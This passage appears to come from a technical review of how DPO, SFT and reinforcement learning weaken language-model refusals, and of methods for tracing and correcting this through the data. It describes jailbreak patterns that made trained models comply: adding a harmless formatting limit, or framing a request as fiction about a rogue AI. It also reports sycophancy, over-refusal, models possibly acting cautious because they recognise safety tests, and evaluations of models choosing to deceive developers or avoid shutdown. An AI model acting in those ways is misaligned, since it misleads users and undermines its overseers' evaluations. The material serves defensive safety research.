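Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to the half of the data that used Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. Training on that half alone gave a rate of 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were the chosen ones, the rate was 0.6%. Training only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had graded produced less than half of the full dataset's increase.

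They then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of generators. The logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' own rates of the behaviour explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Yet the training pairs contained no examples of the behaviour, and the chosen answers endorsed the user's view no more often than the rejected ones.

Blank and colleagues did not test refusals. If refusals behave the same way, a larger generator that refuses less often could make the trained model refuse less often too, even when the pairs cover ordinary subjects. Training separately on each source of pairs, as they did, would be a simple way to find which one lowers a safety score.

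### Tracing a behaviour to individual pairs

A dataset of several hundred thousand pairs is too large to read, so researchers rank the pairs by how much each seems to have contributed to a behaviour. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri did this for OLMo 2 7B in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). Goodfire is a company that studies how AI models work internally and builds commercial tools from that research.

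After DPO, the model still refused many harmful requests, but complied if the user added a harmless instruction about format. For example, neither the SFT nor the DPO checkpoint would write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request included a 50-word limit, the SFT checkpoint still refused every time, while the DPO checkpoint complied in 95% of 100 responses. The effect was stronger in the 32B model.

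#### How the probe works

A probe here is a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Xiao and Aranguri built and used theirs in five steps:

1. They had the language model Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and added formatting instructions to them. They kept the 150 requests that only the DPO checkpoint answered harmfully, and only with the instruction added.
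2. For each of these, they ran both checkpoints' responses through the SFT checkpoint and averaged the activations at layer 20 over each response. They subtracted the average for the SFT response from that for the DPO response.
3. They averaged the 150 differences to get a single direction, which represents the change from refusing to complying.
4. They did the same subtraction for every preference pair, taking the rejected answer's average from the chosen answer's.
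5. They ranked the pairs by how closely their differences pointed in the direction from step 3.

In symbols, the direction $v$ and the score of a pair are

$$
\begin{aligned}
v &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[a(p_i, r_i^{\text{DPO}}) - a(p_i, r_i^{\text{SFT}})\bigr] \\
\text{score}(x, y_c, y_r) &= \cos\bigl(v,\; a(x,y_c) - a(x,y_r)\bigr)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $a(p, r)$ is the average activation for response $r$ to prompt $p$, $N$ is 150, and the cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and −1 when they are opposite. A high score means the chosen answer differs from the rejected one in roughly the way the DPO checkpoint's harmful answers differ from the SFT checkpoint's refusals.

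To check that the direction was related to the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri added it to the SFT checkpoint's activations while it generated responses. The model began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but its responses to the same requests without one hardly changed.

#### What the ranking found

In each of the five highest-scoring pairs, the chosen answer complied and the rejected answer refused. Most of the prompts asked for crude or sexual comedy, for example about a real American football player. None asked for dangerous technical instructions, so a search for words related to weapons or drugs would probably have missed these pairs. Yet pairs like these seem to have made the model more willing to help with requests such as the one for false information.

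The five lowest-scoring pairs had the opposite labels, with refusals as the chosen answers. Some of those refusals were sensible, but one declined to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. The dataset therefore rewarded harmful compliance in some pairs and over-refusal in others.

Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The answer with the highest grade was labelled "chosen", and one picked at random from the rest was labelled "rejected". If the grades depend more on following instructions than on avoiding harm, a detailed harmful answer can score higher than a refusal.

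#### Retraining without the suspect pairs

Any dataset has a highest-scoring pair for any behaviour, so a ranking alone doesn't show what caused the change. Xiao and Aranguri therefore edited the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They tested each new model on 120 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and compared its rate of harmful responses with that of a model trained on the original data.

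| Change to the data | Fall in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | Slightly more over-refusal |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 78% | Slightly more over-refusal, small loss in mathematics |
| Remove all pairs with answers from four of the 20 generators | 84% | No significant loss in mathematics |

The 30,000 pairs are about 8% of the 378,000 in the dataset. Swapping their labels had a larger effect than removing them, which may be because swapped pairs train the model to refuse, while removal only stops the pairs from training it to comply. Xiao and Aranguri take the larger effect as a sign that many labels were wrong. For some pairs, whether the label is wrong depends on the developer's policy. One of the top five involved a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which some developers might allow. For those developers,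 swapping the label would train the model to refuse a request they want it to answer.

Removing whole generators worked best, although it also discards pairs unrelated to safety. Xiao and Aranguri tried four ranking methods, and each gave a different set of four generators to remove. The most effective set came from a version of the probe that compared each pair with the 150 differences one by one and used the closest match.

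They also compared the probe with two other ways of ranking pairs. One had GPT-5-mini rate how toxic the two answers were, and the other estimated each pair's influence from its gradient, the change to the weights that the pair would cause. These methods did better than the probe when few pairs were removed, but the probe did better when 30,000 were removed.

Scoring the full dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with GPT-5-mini. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe, which required each checkpoint to generate 100 responses to each of the 8,000 requests, with and without the formatting instruction, and GPT-5-mini to score all of these roughly 3.2 million responses. A developer who already has a list of prompts on which the model regressed could avoid most of this cost.

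*Concept Influence* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such a simple method can work. It shows that probe scores approximate a calculation of how each training example affects a concept inside the model, and reports that the probe was about 20 times faster than that calculation.

### Predicting the effect before training

The probe requires examples of a behaviour that has already appeared. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, also from Goodfire, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead try to predict what a model will learn from a preference dataset before training begins. Goodfire calls this predictive data debugging.

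The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as religious texts or the wording of a refusal. Bhalla and colleagues group features that tend to be active together, then group preference pairs whose answers are on similar subjects. For each group of features $m$ and each pair $i$, they calculate

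$$
u_{i,m} = \frac{\text{features in } m \text{ active in the chosen answer} - \text{features in } m \text{ active in the rejected answer}}{\text{number of features in } m}
$$

A feature counts as active in an answer if it appears in more than a small share of the text. If a group has ten features, and seven are active in the chosen answer but two in the rejected one, $u$ is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The next step is to compare the average of $u$ across pairs on one subject with its average in the rest of the dataset. A large positive difference suggests that training will strengthen those features on that subject. The comparison matters because chosen answers may be longer in general, which makes many features more likely to appear.

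Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3. They compared responses from before and after DPO and measured how much each group of features had changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes between groups (an R² of 0.9). A second version of the method, for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, reached an R² of 0.58.

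The R² of 0.9 was measured on prompts from Dolci itself, using the same autoencoder for both the data and the responses, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts safety scores. The method correctly predicted that refusals would weaken, and the trained model scored lower on an overall safety evaluation that used benchmarks such as HarmBench and XSTest. But the method predicted only the direction of the change, so a developer would still need to train the model to find out how large the drop is.

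#### Harmful requests presented as fiction

Many of the pairs that weakened refusal used a fictional setting to justify a harmful request. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes one in which the user asks the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a dealer for an unnamed substance. The chosen answer plays along, while the rejected one refuses.

The DPO model made a similar mistake. The SFT checkpoint refused a request for details of an illegal gun modification, supposedly for a thriller, but the DPO model tried to help. After the researchers corrected for the suspect data, the model refused again.

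Ai2 (2026), which built the dataset, attributes part of the safety regression to pairs like these. The rest may have other causes, such as displacement or a general shift away from refusing. Bhalla and colleagues found signs of such a shift. In the four models they tested, the DPO versions refused fewer harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than the SFT versions.

Bhalla and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Olmo 3 Instruct's HarmBench scores, which rose during DPO. But Olmo's developers counted safe responses, while Bhalla and colleagues counted refusals, so replies that neither refuse nor help could explain the difference.

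### Changing what the pairs teach

Once developers know which concept they want a model not to learn, they can remove the pairs that teach it or change how the model learns from them. Bhalla and colleagues compared four methods:

- **Data filtering** removes whole pairs, or only the tokens in them that express the concept.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training. The model can then attribute the behaviour to the instruction, which is absent when people use the model.
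- **Activation steering** adds a direction to the model's activations during training so that the model already expresses the concept and has less reason to learn it.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the concept from the reward.

For reward shaping, let $s(x,y)$ measure how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted concept. Bhalla and colleagues replace the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda s$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Substituting this into the derivation of DPO gives the loss

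$$
\ell = -\log \sigma\bigl(u + \lambda\,[\,s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)\,]\bigr)
$$

where $u$ is the usual quantity inside the logistic function, which is zero at the start of training. Suppose that $s$ is 1 for an answer that complies with a harmful request and 0 for a refusal, and that $\lambda = 2$. In ordinary DPO, every pair starts by pushing on the weights with a factor of $1 - \sigma(0) = 0.5$. With the correction, a pair that prefers compliance starts with a factor of $1 - \sigma(2) \approx 0.12$, and a pair that prefers refusal starts with $1 - \sigma(-2) \approx 0.88$. The correction weakens the first pair and strengthens the second, so it can make a model refuse more harmful requests than the original data would have taught it to. Filtering can only remove the influence of the first pair.

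#### Effects on safety and capability

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the methods on traits they had planted in the data. In one case, they rewrote 5% of the SFT and DPO data so that the preferred answers mentioned goblins, and about half of the trained model's responses then mentioned them too. All four methods greatly reduced the planted traits, although filtering individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits such as overconfidence.

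They then tried to prevent the loss of refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It kept much of DPO's improvement on general benchmarks, and changing $\lambda$ let them trade some of that improvement for more refusals.

Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit here, so the reported results exclude it. Activation steering did poorly when applied to the chosen answers to encourage refusal. It seemed to weaken the direction in the activations that controls refusal, perhaps because the model learned to counteract the steering. Steering worked better on the rejected answers, because pushing the model towards refusal while it processed them made it less likely to learn that refusals are bad.

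The methods worked less well on narrower behaviours. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop the model from flattering users who asked pseudo-scientific physics questions, from writing a strange type of fan fiction, from recognising benchmark questions and from inventing links to sensitive resources. The best method reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

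#### Goodfire's interest in the results

Goodfire is building these methods into Silico, a platform for model developers, and its announcement of the research includes an invitation to sign up for early access. Goodfire describes the results more confidently there than Bhalla and colleagues do in the paper. It says that training on the corrected data gives a similar improvement in performance without the loss of safety. Bhalla and colleagues report that the results varied by method and model, and that reward shaping kept much of the improvement but not all of it.

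The company's commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, and others can repeat the experiments because the Olmo data and checkpoints are public. Outside researchers have applied the probe method to other behaviours, with less success.

### Changes in Olmo's values

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) studies the same question through the values that Olmo 3 7B Instruct expresses in its answers. Safety-related values became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. This agrees with the AILuminate audit of the same model, in which the unsafe rate nearly doubled during DPO.

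Sun and colleagues also tried to predict the changes during DPO from the preference data alone. As in Goodfire's probe method, they calculated the difference in activations between the two answers in each pair, then measured how far these differences pointed in the direction of each value. The predicted and actual changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741, where 1 would mean that the method had ranked all the changes in the right order.

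Most of the change in values came from the model's lower tendency to refuse. Sun and colleagues think their method was probably detecting this one tendency rather than many separate values. The result still helps in studying safety regressions, because it suggests that the preference data as a whole favoured answering over refusing. It doesn't show which preference pairs were responsible or how many a developer would need to remove.

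### When filtering fails

Filtering works best when a small share of the data causes the behaviour. Blank and colleagues applied the probe method to sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B and removed up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs, but the model remained just as sycophantic. When they trained on random samples, about 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could discard more than 70% of the data at random without reducing sycophancy.

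Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found the same problem in SFT. They trained a small add-on to the weights of Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples from the Think SFT data. They then chose seven behaviours that appeared during training. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with probes, a language-model judge and other methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random.

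One of the behaviours was telling upset users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained such wording, yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say it less. Removing bold formatting from every example did not reduce the share of answers with bold text either. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned many of these habits before SFT, as part of a general idea of how an assistant behaves, and that almost any assistant data would bring them out.

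Refusal was the main exception, because removing the examples that probes or the judge ranked highest made the model refuse less often. Training on coding problems alone did not increase refusals, but adding the highest-ranked refusal examples to the coding data did. Refusal in SFT therefore seems to depend on a limited set of examples that developers can find.

This is encouraging for developers who want to trace a safety regression, but Rosser and Lee removed examples that taught refusal, while these developers want to remove pairs that teach compliance. They also studied small-scale SFT, not DPO. The closest evidence for DPO is the OLMo 2 experiment, where removing 8% of the pairs eliminated 63% of the harmful responses to one type of prompt. The remaining 37% could come from pairs that the probe ranked too low or from a weaker signal spread through the rest of the data.

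If removing the suspect pairs and removing the same number at random give similar results over several training seeds, either the ranking is poor or the behaviour doesn't depend on a small set of pairs. Planting known harmful examples in the data can test the ranking. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, and the model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that the judge ranked highest reduced this to zero, while removing 6,000 at random reduced it only to 13.9%. Their ranking methods could find harmful examples when these formed a distinct group, so poor ranking is a less likely reason for the failures on ordinary SFT data.

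If the signal is spread through the data, changing the models that generate the answers is more promising than searching for more bad pairs. Blank and colleagues recommend using models with similar rates of sycophancy to write the chosen and rejected answers. For refusals, a developer could test each candidate model on harmful and harmless prompts before creating the dataset. A model that often complies with harmful requests could still write answers about mathematics or code, while a safer one answers the safety prompts.

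## How earlier training affects what is lost

Two models with almost the same safety score can lose very different amounts of safety in the same later training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the assistants Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 1.1 7B IT on summaries of everyday chat conversations. The share of 330 harmful requests that Llama answered harmfully rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, while Gemma's share rose from 1.8% to 2.0%.

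Llama and Gemma differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what made one of them more fragile. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, July 2026) reports a more controlled experiment, in which models differed only in the last text they were trained on before SFT.

### Six branches of one model

Lu and colleagues started from a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B that had seen about 49 billion tokens. They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of its earlier pretraining. Each copy, or branch, got a different kind of text in this final window:

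- educational web pages
- web pages chosen with a different quality filter
- writing about norms and how AI systems should behave
- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text

All six then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, including some refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Lu and colleagues repeated both stages with three seeds.

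They measured the loss as refusal erosion, and compared each branch with the one trained on ordinary web pages:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E_b(c) &= R_b(\theta_c^{\text{SFT}}) - R_b(\theta_c^{\text{DPO}}) \\
P_b(c) &= E_b(\text{web}) - E_b(c)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $R_b(\theta)$ is the share of harmful prompts in benchmark $b$ that a checkpoint with weights $\theta$ refuses, $E_b(c)$ is the erosion in branch $c$, and $P_b(c)$ is its protection. Suppose the web branch's refusal rate falls from 90% to 60% and another branch's falls from 85% to 65%. The erosion is 30 points in the web branch and 20 in the other, so the other branch has a protection of 10 points even though it started lower. Comparing only the final rates would mix up a branch's loss with its starting rate.

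| Benchmark | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, harmful prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of the harmful prompts and the safety branch refused 88.2%. After DPO, the web branch refused 57.3% and the safety branch 64.2%. The two branches had also scored about the same on instruction-following and general ability after SFT, so a developer would have had no reason at that stage to prefer the safety branch.

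The six branches differed slightly after SFT. An analysis of variance gave F = 3.3, just past the usual 5% significance threshold for three seeds per branch. But the web branch started slightly ahead of the safety branch, so a better start can't explain why the safety branch finished higher.

Lu and colleagues counted refusals by searching for ten phrases in the first 300 characters of each response. They then labelled a new set of responses with both this method and WildGuard, and the two agreed on 97–99% of them. The safety branch was still better protected when measured with WildGuard's labels.

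### The content and order of the last text

The second set of web pages and the mathematical text gave no protection. The writing about norms gave no consistent protection, although it contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text. Copying the wording of refusals is therefore unlikely to explain the safety text's protective effect.

The synthetic educational text gave strong protection on XSTest but little on AdvBench. After DPO, this branch's overall refusal rate was statistically indistinguishable from the safety branch's (p = 0.59). Text can help without being about safety, but nobody knows what these two corpora have in common.

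Some of the benefit comes from the extra training itself. A copy that went straight from the 49-billion-token checkpoint to SFT lost 37.8 points during DPO, 5.6 more than the web branch.

To test the effect of order, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on both the safety text and the second set of web pages. The branch trained on the safety text last lost an average of 20.9 points during DPO. The branch trained on it first lost 35.9, because another 500 million tokens of web text had been enough to remove the protection.

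### Reinforcement learning and a second model

Lu and colleagues also found the difference when they replaced DPO with GRPO on two arithmetic tasks: finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and Countdown, which involves combining several numbers to reach a target. They also repeated the DPO comparison on Pythia 1B, a model from another family.

| Later training | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text |
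|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, DPO | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| OLMo 2, GRPO on common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| OLMo 2, GRPO on Countdown | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| Pythia, DPO | 25.3 | 10.5 |

The safety branch kept its refusals even though it learned about as much as the other branch. The two OLMo branches reached 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy on common divisors, and 40.0% and 39.8% on Countdown. In a check on one seed, DPO also changed the weights of both branches by almost exactly the same amount.

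The Pythia branches were less evenly matched after SFT, when the web branch refused 84.3% of harmful prompts and the safety branch refused 79.6%. The safety branch still ended with the higher refusal rate, at 69.1% compared with 59.0% for the web branch.

### Protected refusals are not always useful ones

In OLMo, the safety text also preserved over-refusal. On OR-Bench-Hard, which consists mostly of harmless requests that look harmful, the safety branch lost 12.8 fewer points of refusal than the web branch, by WildGuard's labels. The difference was smaller on the four harmful sets in the same check, ranging from 1.4 to 12.2 points. In Pythia, over-refusal after DPO was the same in both branches.

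The two OLMo branches differed at most weakly in how often WildGuard classified their responses as harmful. The final window therefore preserved a general tendency to refuse, but there is little evidence that it made the model's responses safer. The window also lowered average accuracy on four general benchmarks by about 0.9 points.

### Shallow safety alignment

Refusals may be easy to lose because refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. They compared the next-token probabilities of an aligned model and its base model at each position in harmful answers to harmful requests. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

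The opening tokens also have a large effect on the rest of the answer. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made each answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they gave the aligned version the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give harmful help 42.1% of the time.

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token times that of the rest:

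$$
\pi(h\mid x) = \pi(h_1\mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1}\mid x, h_1)
$$

If the first token of an answer has a probability of 1%, and the rest follows that token 90% of the time, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9%. Training that raises the first token's probability to 50% raises the whole answer's probability to 45%, even if it changes nothing else.

Ordinary refusal training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write SFT examples don't write responses that start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening, so it is never penalised for what it would have written after one.

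On this account, a later stage can weaken refusals without any harmful data, by changing how answers begin. DPO pairs that reward direct, detailed answers might do this. Qi and colleagues tested the idea with SFT. When they limited changes to the first five tokens during training on chat summaries, Llama's rate of harmful answers ended at 3.2% instead of 23.4%. They did not test RLVR or DPO on general preference data, so the account remains a prediction for those stages.

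Shallow refusals could also explain why models with equal refusal rates can pose different risks, since a refusal rate doesn't show what a model would do after starting an unsafe answer. The safety text in Lu and colleagues' experiment contained unsafe drafts followed by criticism of them, much like the examples that Qi and colleagues used to deepen refusals. The text may have taught the model to abandon an unsafe answer partway through, but Lu and colleagues did not test this.

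*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned, though it cites Qi and colleagues for the claim. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) instead proposes that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a refusal-producing mechanism on the output side of the model. This is meant to explain why refusals are easy both to lose and to recover.

### Does safety data have to come last?

Introducing data early helped in other experiments. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, mixed music-related text into the pretraining of a 135-million-parameter model. They then trained it on the same music data until it stopped improving, and finally on chemistry. Before the chemistry training, the amount of music text in pretraining made almost no difference to performance on music. Afterwards, models that had seen more of it had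 forgotten less.

Feng and colleagues explain this with a simplified linear network. Without early exposure, the network can learn the new skill only by altering features that other tasks also use, and later training overwrites them. Early exposure creates separate features for the skill, which later training on other subjects does not change. They found a similar benefit in a model with one billion weights, but did not test refusals, preference training or reinforcement learning.

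In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They began adding safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. The differences in safety were clearest after fine-tuning on school mathematics, when the model that began receiving safety data at 20% was the safest under ordinary sampling.

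This is consistent with the order test on OLMo 2, because all three of these schedules continued the safety data to the end of pretraining, while the OLMo 2 branch that lost its protection saw safety text early and then none until SFT. However, an earlier start also meant more safety data in total, so Sam and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of timing and quantity.

Teaching values throughout pretraining does not guarantee that a model's refusals will survive later training. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short reflections on an assistant's values into about a tenth of a 3B model's pretraining documents. After post-training and then further training on chemistry, direct harmful requests succeeded 20–60% of the time across their models, up from about 2%. Models that saw the reflections throughout pretraining were no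 better protected from this loss. They did keep their lead in following the stated values and choosing well in moral dilemmas, so refusals and values may differ in how well they last.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from teaching a model during pretraining to check whether its own text is safe. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning quickly erased this habit when the model had learned it only in post-training, but erased it more slowly when the model had also learned it in pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning did little damage to the habit in either case.

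### Pretraining on descriptions of well-behaved AI

Developers can also try to influence a model's values through the text about AI in its training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9B-parameter models from scratch, with about 1% of the training text made up of synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and act well. They then had the models choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving their developers or avoiding shutdown. The base model trained without the documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained with them.

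Tice and colleagues then applied SFT and DPO based on the Olmo 3 recipe. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before and after this post-training, including for models trained on the documents only late in pretraining.

| Documents about well-behaved AI | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout pretraining | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Only in the last 50 billion tokens | 6.0% | 24.2% |
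| Only in an extra 1 billion tokens at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Post-training improved the model that had seen no such documents and made the other three worse, though all three still did much better than the first. The small rise in the second row depends on the prompt, since telling the post-trained model to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered its rate to 9.3%. With the same instruction, the model in the last row was at 9.4%, still far above 0.9%.

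Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch in the data. Their documents were about deception and the pursuit of power, while Olmo 3's safety data mostly concern toxic content and requests for dangerous help. This is plausible, but they did not test it with better-matched data. The mismatch also can't be the whole explanation, because all the models had the same post-training but lost very different amounts. The model trained on the documents throughout pretraining lost least, but it was also trained on about ten times as many of them.

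The experiment has one training run per condition and no separate results for SFT and DPO, so DPO may not have caused the rise. The questions also do not measure refusals. Still, the results show, as the OLMo 2 branches do, that the model with the best score before a stage may not be the best model after it.

The remaining benefit changed little after another 728 million tokens of harmless training on Python and multiple-choice questions. But it did not protect against fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which made all four models tested broadly misaligned.

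### Why large models may behave differently

The protection that Lu and colleagues found shrank when they added the safety text to later checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B.

| Earlier pretraining | Final window | Window's share of earlier pretraining | Average protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 500 million | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion tokens | 500 million | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion tokens | 500 million | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

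The first figure differs from the earlier 8.2 because these averages include prompts that overlap with the safety text. The second figure is uncertain because it has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the window's relative size matters. When they cut the window at the 49-billion-token checkpoint to 5 million tokens, it gave almost no protection, but a window of 50 million had a clear effect. However, the longer-trained models were also less fragile. With 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, both branches still refused about 85% of harmful prompts after DPO, so the safety text had less erosion to prevent.

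If the effect depends on the safety corpus's size relative to the pretraining data, the method would be expensive for a modern model. One per cent of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens is 59 billion, and the safety corpus had only 219 million unique tokens. A developer would have to repeat the corpus about 270 times or write far more text.

The main experiment also used a very weak model. After DPO, both branches scored about 25–26% on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%. A model this weak can offer little harmful help, which may be one reason the branches hardly differed in harmful output. UltraFeedback is also a general dataset, whereas Olmo 3 Instruct's DPO data includes safety prompts, which could reduce the erosion.

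Small experiments can also underestimate an effect. Minder and colleagues compared adding their reflections throughout pretraining with adding them only at the end. On moral dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points in a 1.7B model to 19 points in a 3B model that had also trained on five times as many tokens. On jailbreaks, adding the reflections only at the end worked at least as well at both sizes.

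### What to test before DPO

A developer choosing between SFT checkpoints should run a trial of the planned DPO stage from each one and compare how much refusal rates fall. The trial needs more than one seed, because the DPO seed alone can change refusal rates by several points. A short trial could also easily miss a difference that matters later. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the two branches differed by 8.2 points after the full 469 steps on UltraFeedback, but by only 2.3 points after about 160 steps on Chatbot Arena votes. The two runs also used different preference data, so length may not explain the whole gap.

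The trial should also include harmless prompts, to catch over-refusal, and a judge that checks for harmful help.

A check that takes less compute is to supply the first 5, 10 or 20 tokens of a harmful answer and count how often each checkpoint returns to refusing. If two checkpoints have the same refusal rate but one returns to refusing less often, its refusals are probably shallower. Nobody has yet shown that this check predicts erosion during DPO, so it can't replace the trial run.

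Developers who start from someone else's model should also find out what it was trained on last. Lu and colleagues recommend that model publishers report this alongside benchmark scores.

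## What reinforcement learning restores and what it only appears to restore

Reinforcement learning lowered the safety average in three of the six published models and raised it in the other three, although the Olmo 3 data for this stage include no dedicated safety set. The largest rise came later, when the Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 Think 32B for about three more weeks and its safety average went from 68.8 to 83.6. The model may have become better at recognising harmful requests, more likely to treat any unusual prompt as harmful, or more cautious because it recognised safety tests.

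### What the Olmo 3 training rewards

Ettinger and colleagues used prompts on the same four subjects for the Think and Instruct models, but in different amounts.

| Subject | Think prompts | Instruct prompts | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30,186 | 64,000 | A result that matches the reference answer |
| Code | 23,110 | 20,000 | Passing test cases |
| Instruction-following | 30,186 | 38,000 | Meeting every constraint in the prompt |
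| General chat | 21,387 | 49,950 | A high grade from a language model |
| Total | 104,869 | 171,950 | |

Only the chat prompts are likely to include many requests that a model should refuse. In the Think set, a third of these prompts came from the Tülu 3 SFT collection, which contains safety examples, and another third came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. The remaining third are university-level exam questions.

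For the Tülu 3 prompts, Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the text and extract a reference answer from the SFT data. A small model then answered each prompt eight times, and they dropped prompts if its answers shared very few or very many words with the reference. They also removed prompts about code and mathematics by hand. None of these steps targets safety prompts, so some probably remain. The dataset is public, so anyone could count them.

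Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning switched off, graded the quality of the chat answers. It compared each answer with the reference if there was one and otherwise judged the answer alone.

### How refusals can change without a safety set

The chat grades can directly change how often the model refuses. Suppose it answers a harmful chat prompt eight times and refuses three times. If Qwen3 32B gives each refusal 0.9 and each harmful answer 0.5, the mean is 0.65. The refusals then have an advantage of +0.25 and the harmful answers −0.15, so training makes refusals more likely. If it instead gives refusals 0.2 and detailed harmful answers 0.8, the advantages are −0.375 and +0.225, and training makes refusals less likely. For a harmful prompt from the Tülu 3 collection, the reference answer would usually be a refusal, which should favour the first outcome, but WildChat prompts lack that protection.

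This can only strengthen refusals that the model sometimes produces. If all eight answers comply, the grades just teach the model to comply better.

Training on the other three subjects can affect refusals because it changes the same weights. In the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, GRPO on arithmetic alone lowered refusal rates by 6 to 18 points. Olmo 3's training has no KL penalty, and it allows slightly larger increases than decreases in a token's probability. But a KL penalty does not guarantee stable refusals, since Tülu 3 was trained with one and its safety scores still fell.

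Reinforcement learning can also change the reasoning a Think model writes before it answers. If more of that reasoning is about what the user wants, or whether the request is a test, the model may refuse more often even if no reward depended on whether it refused.

The starting score also matters. The three models that lost points averaged 87 or more after DPO, while the two Think models that gained about 3 points started below 68 and already refused few jailbreaks, so their refusal rate could not fall much.

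### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

The RL-Zero models, which had no SFT or DPO, show how much the choice of reward can matter. The table gives the full results from the audit by Latif and colleagues. Its last column is the share of requests the models fulfilled, according to SORRY-Bench's own judge.

| Model | SORRY-Bench unsafe rate | AILuminate unsafe rate | SORRY-Bench requests fulfilled |
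|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Trained on instruction-following | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| Trained on a mixture | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |
| Trained on code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| Trained on mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| Trained on general chat | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |

The fall after training on instruction-following is the clearest result. It appears on both benchmarks and with both judges, and is far too large to be chance. Training on mathematics had no clear effect. The unsafe rate fell by 3.9 points on SORRY-Bench and rose by 3.8 on AILuminate, and both changes are smaller than two standard errors.

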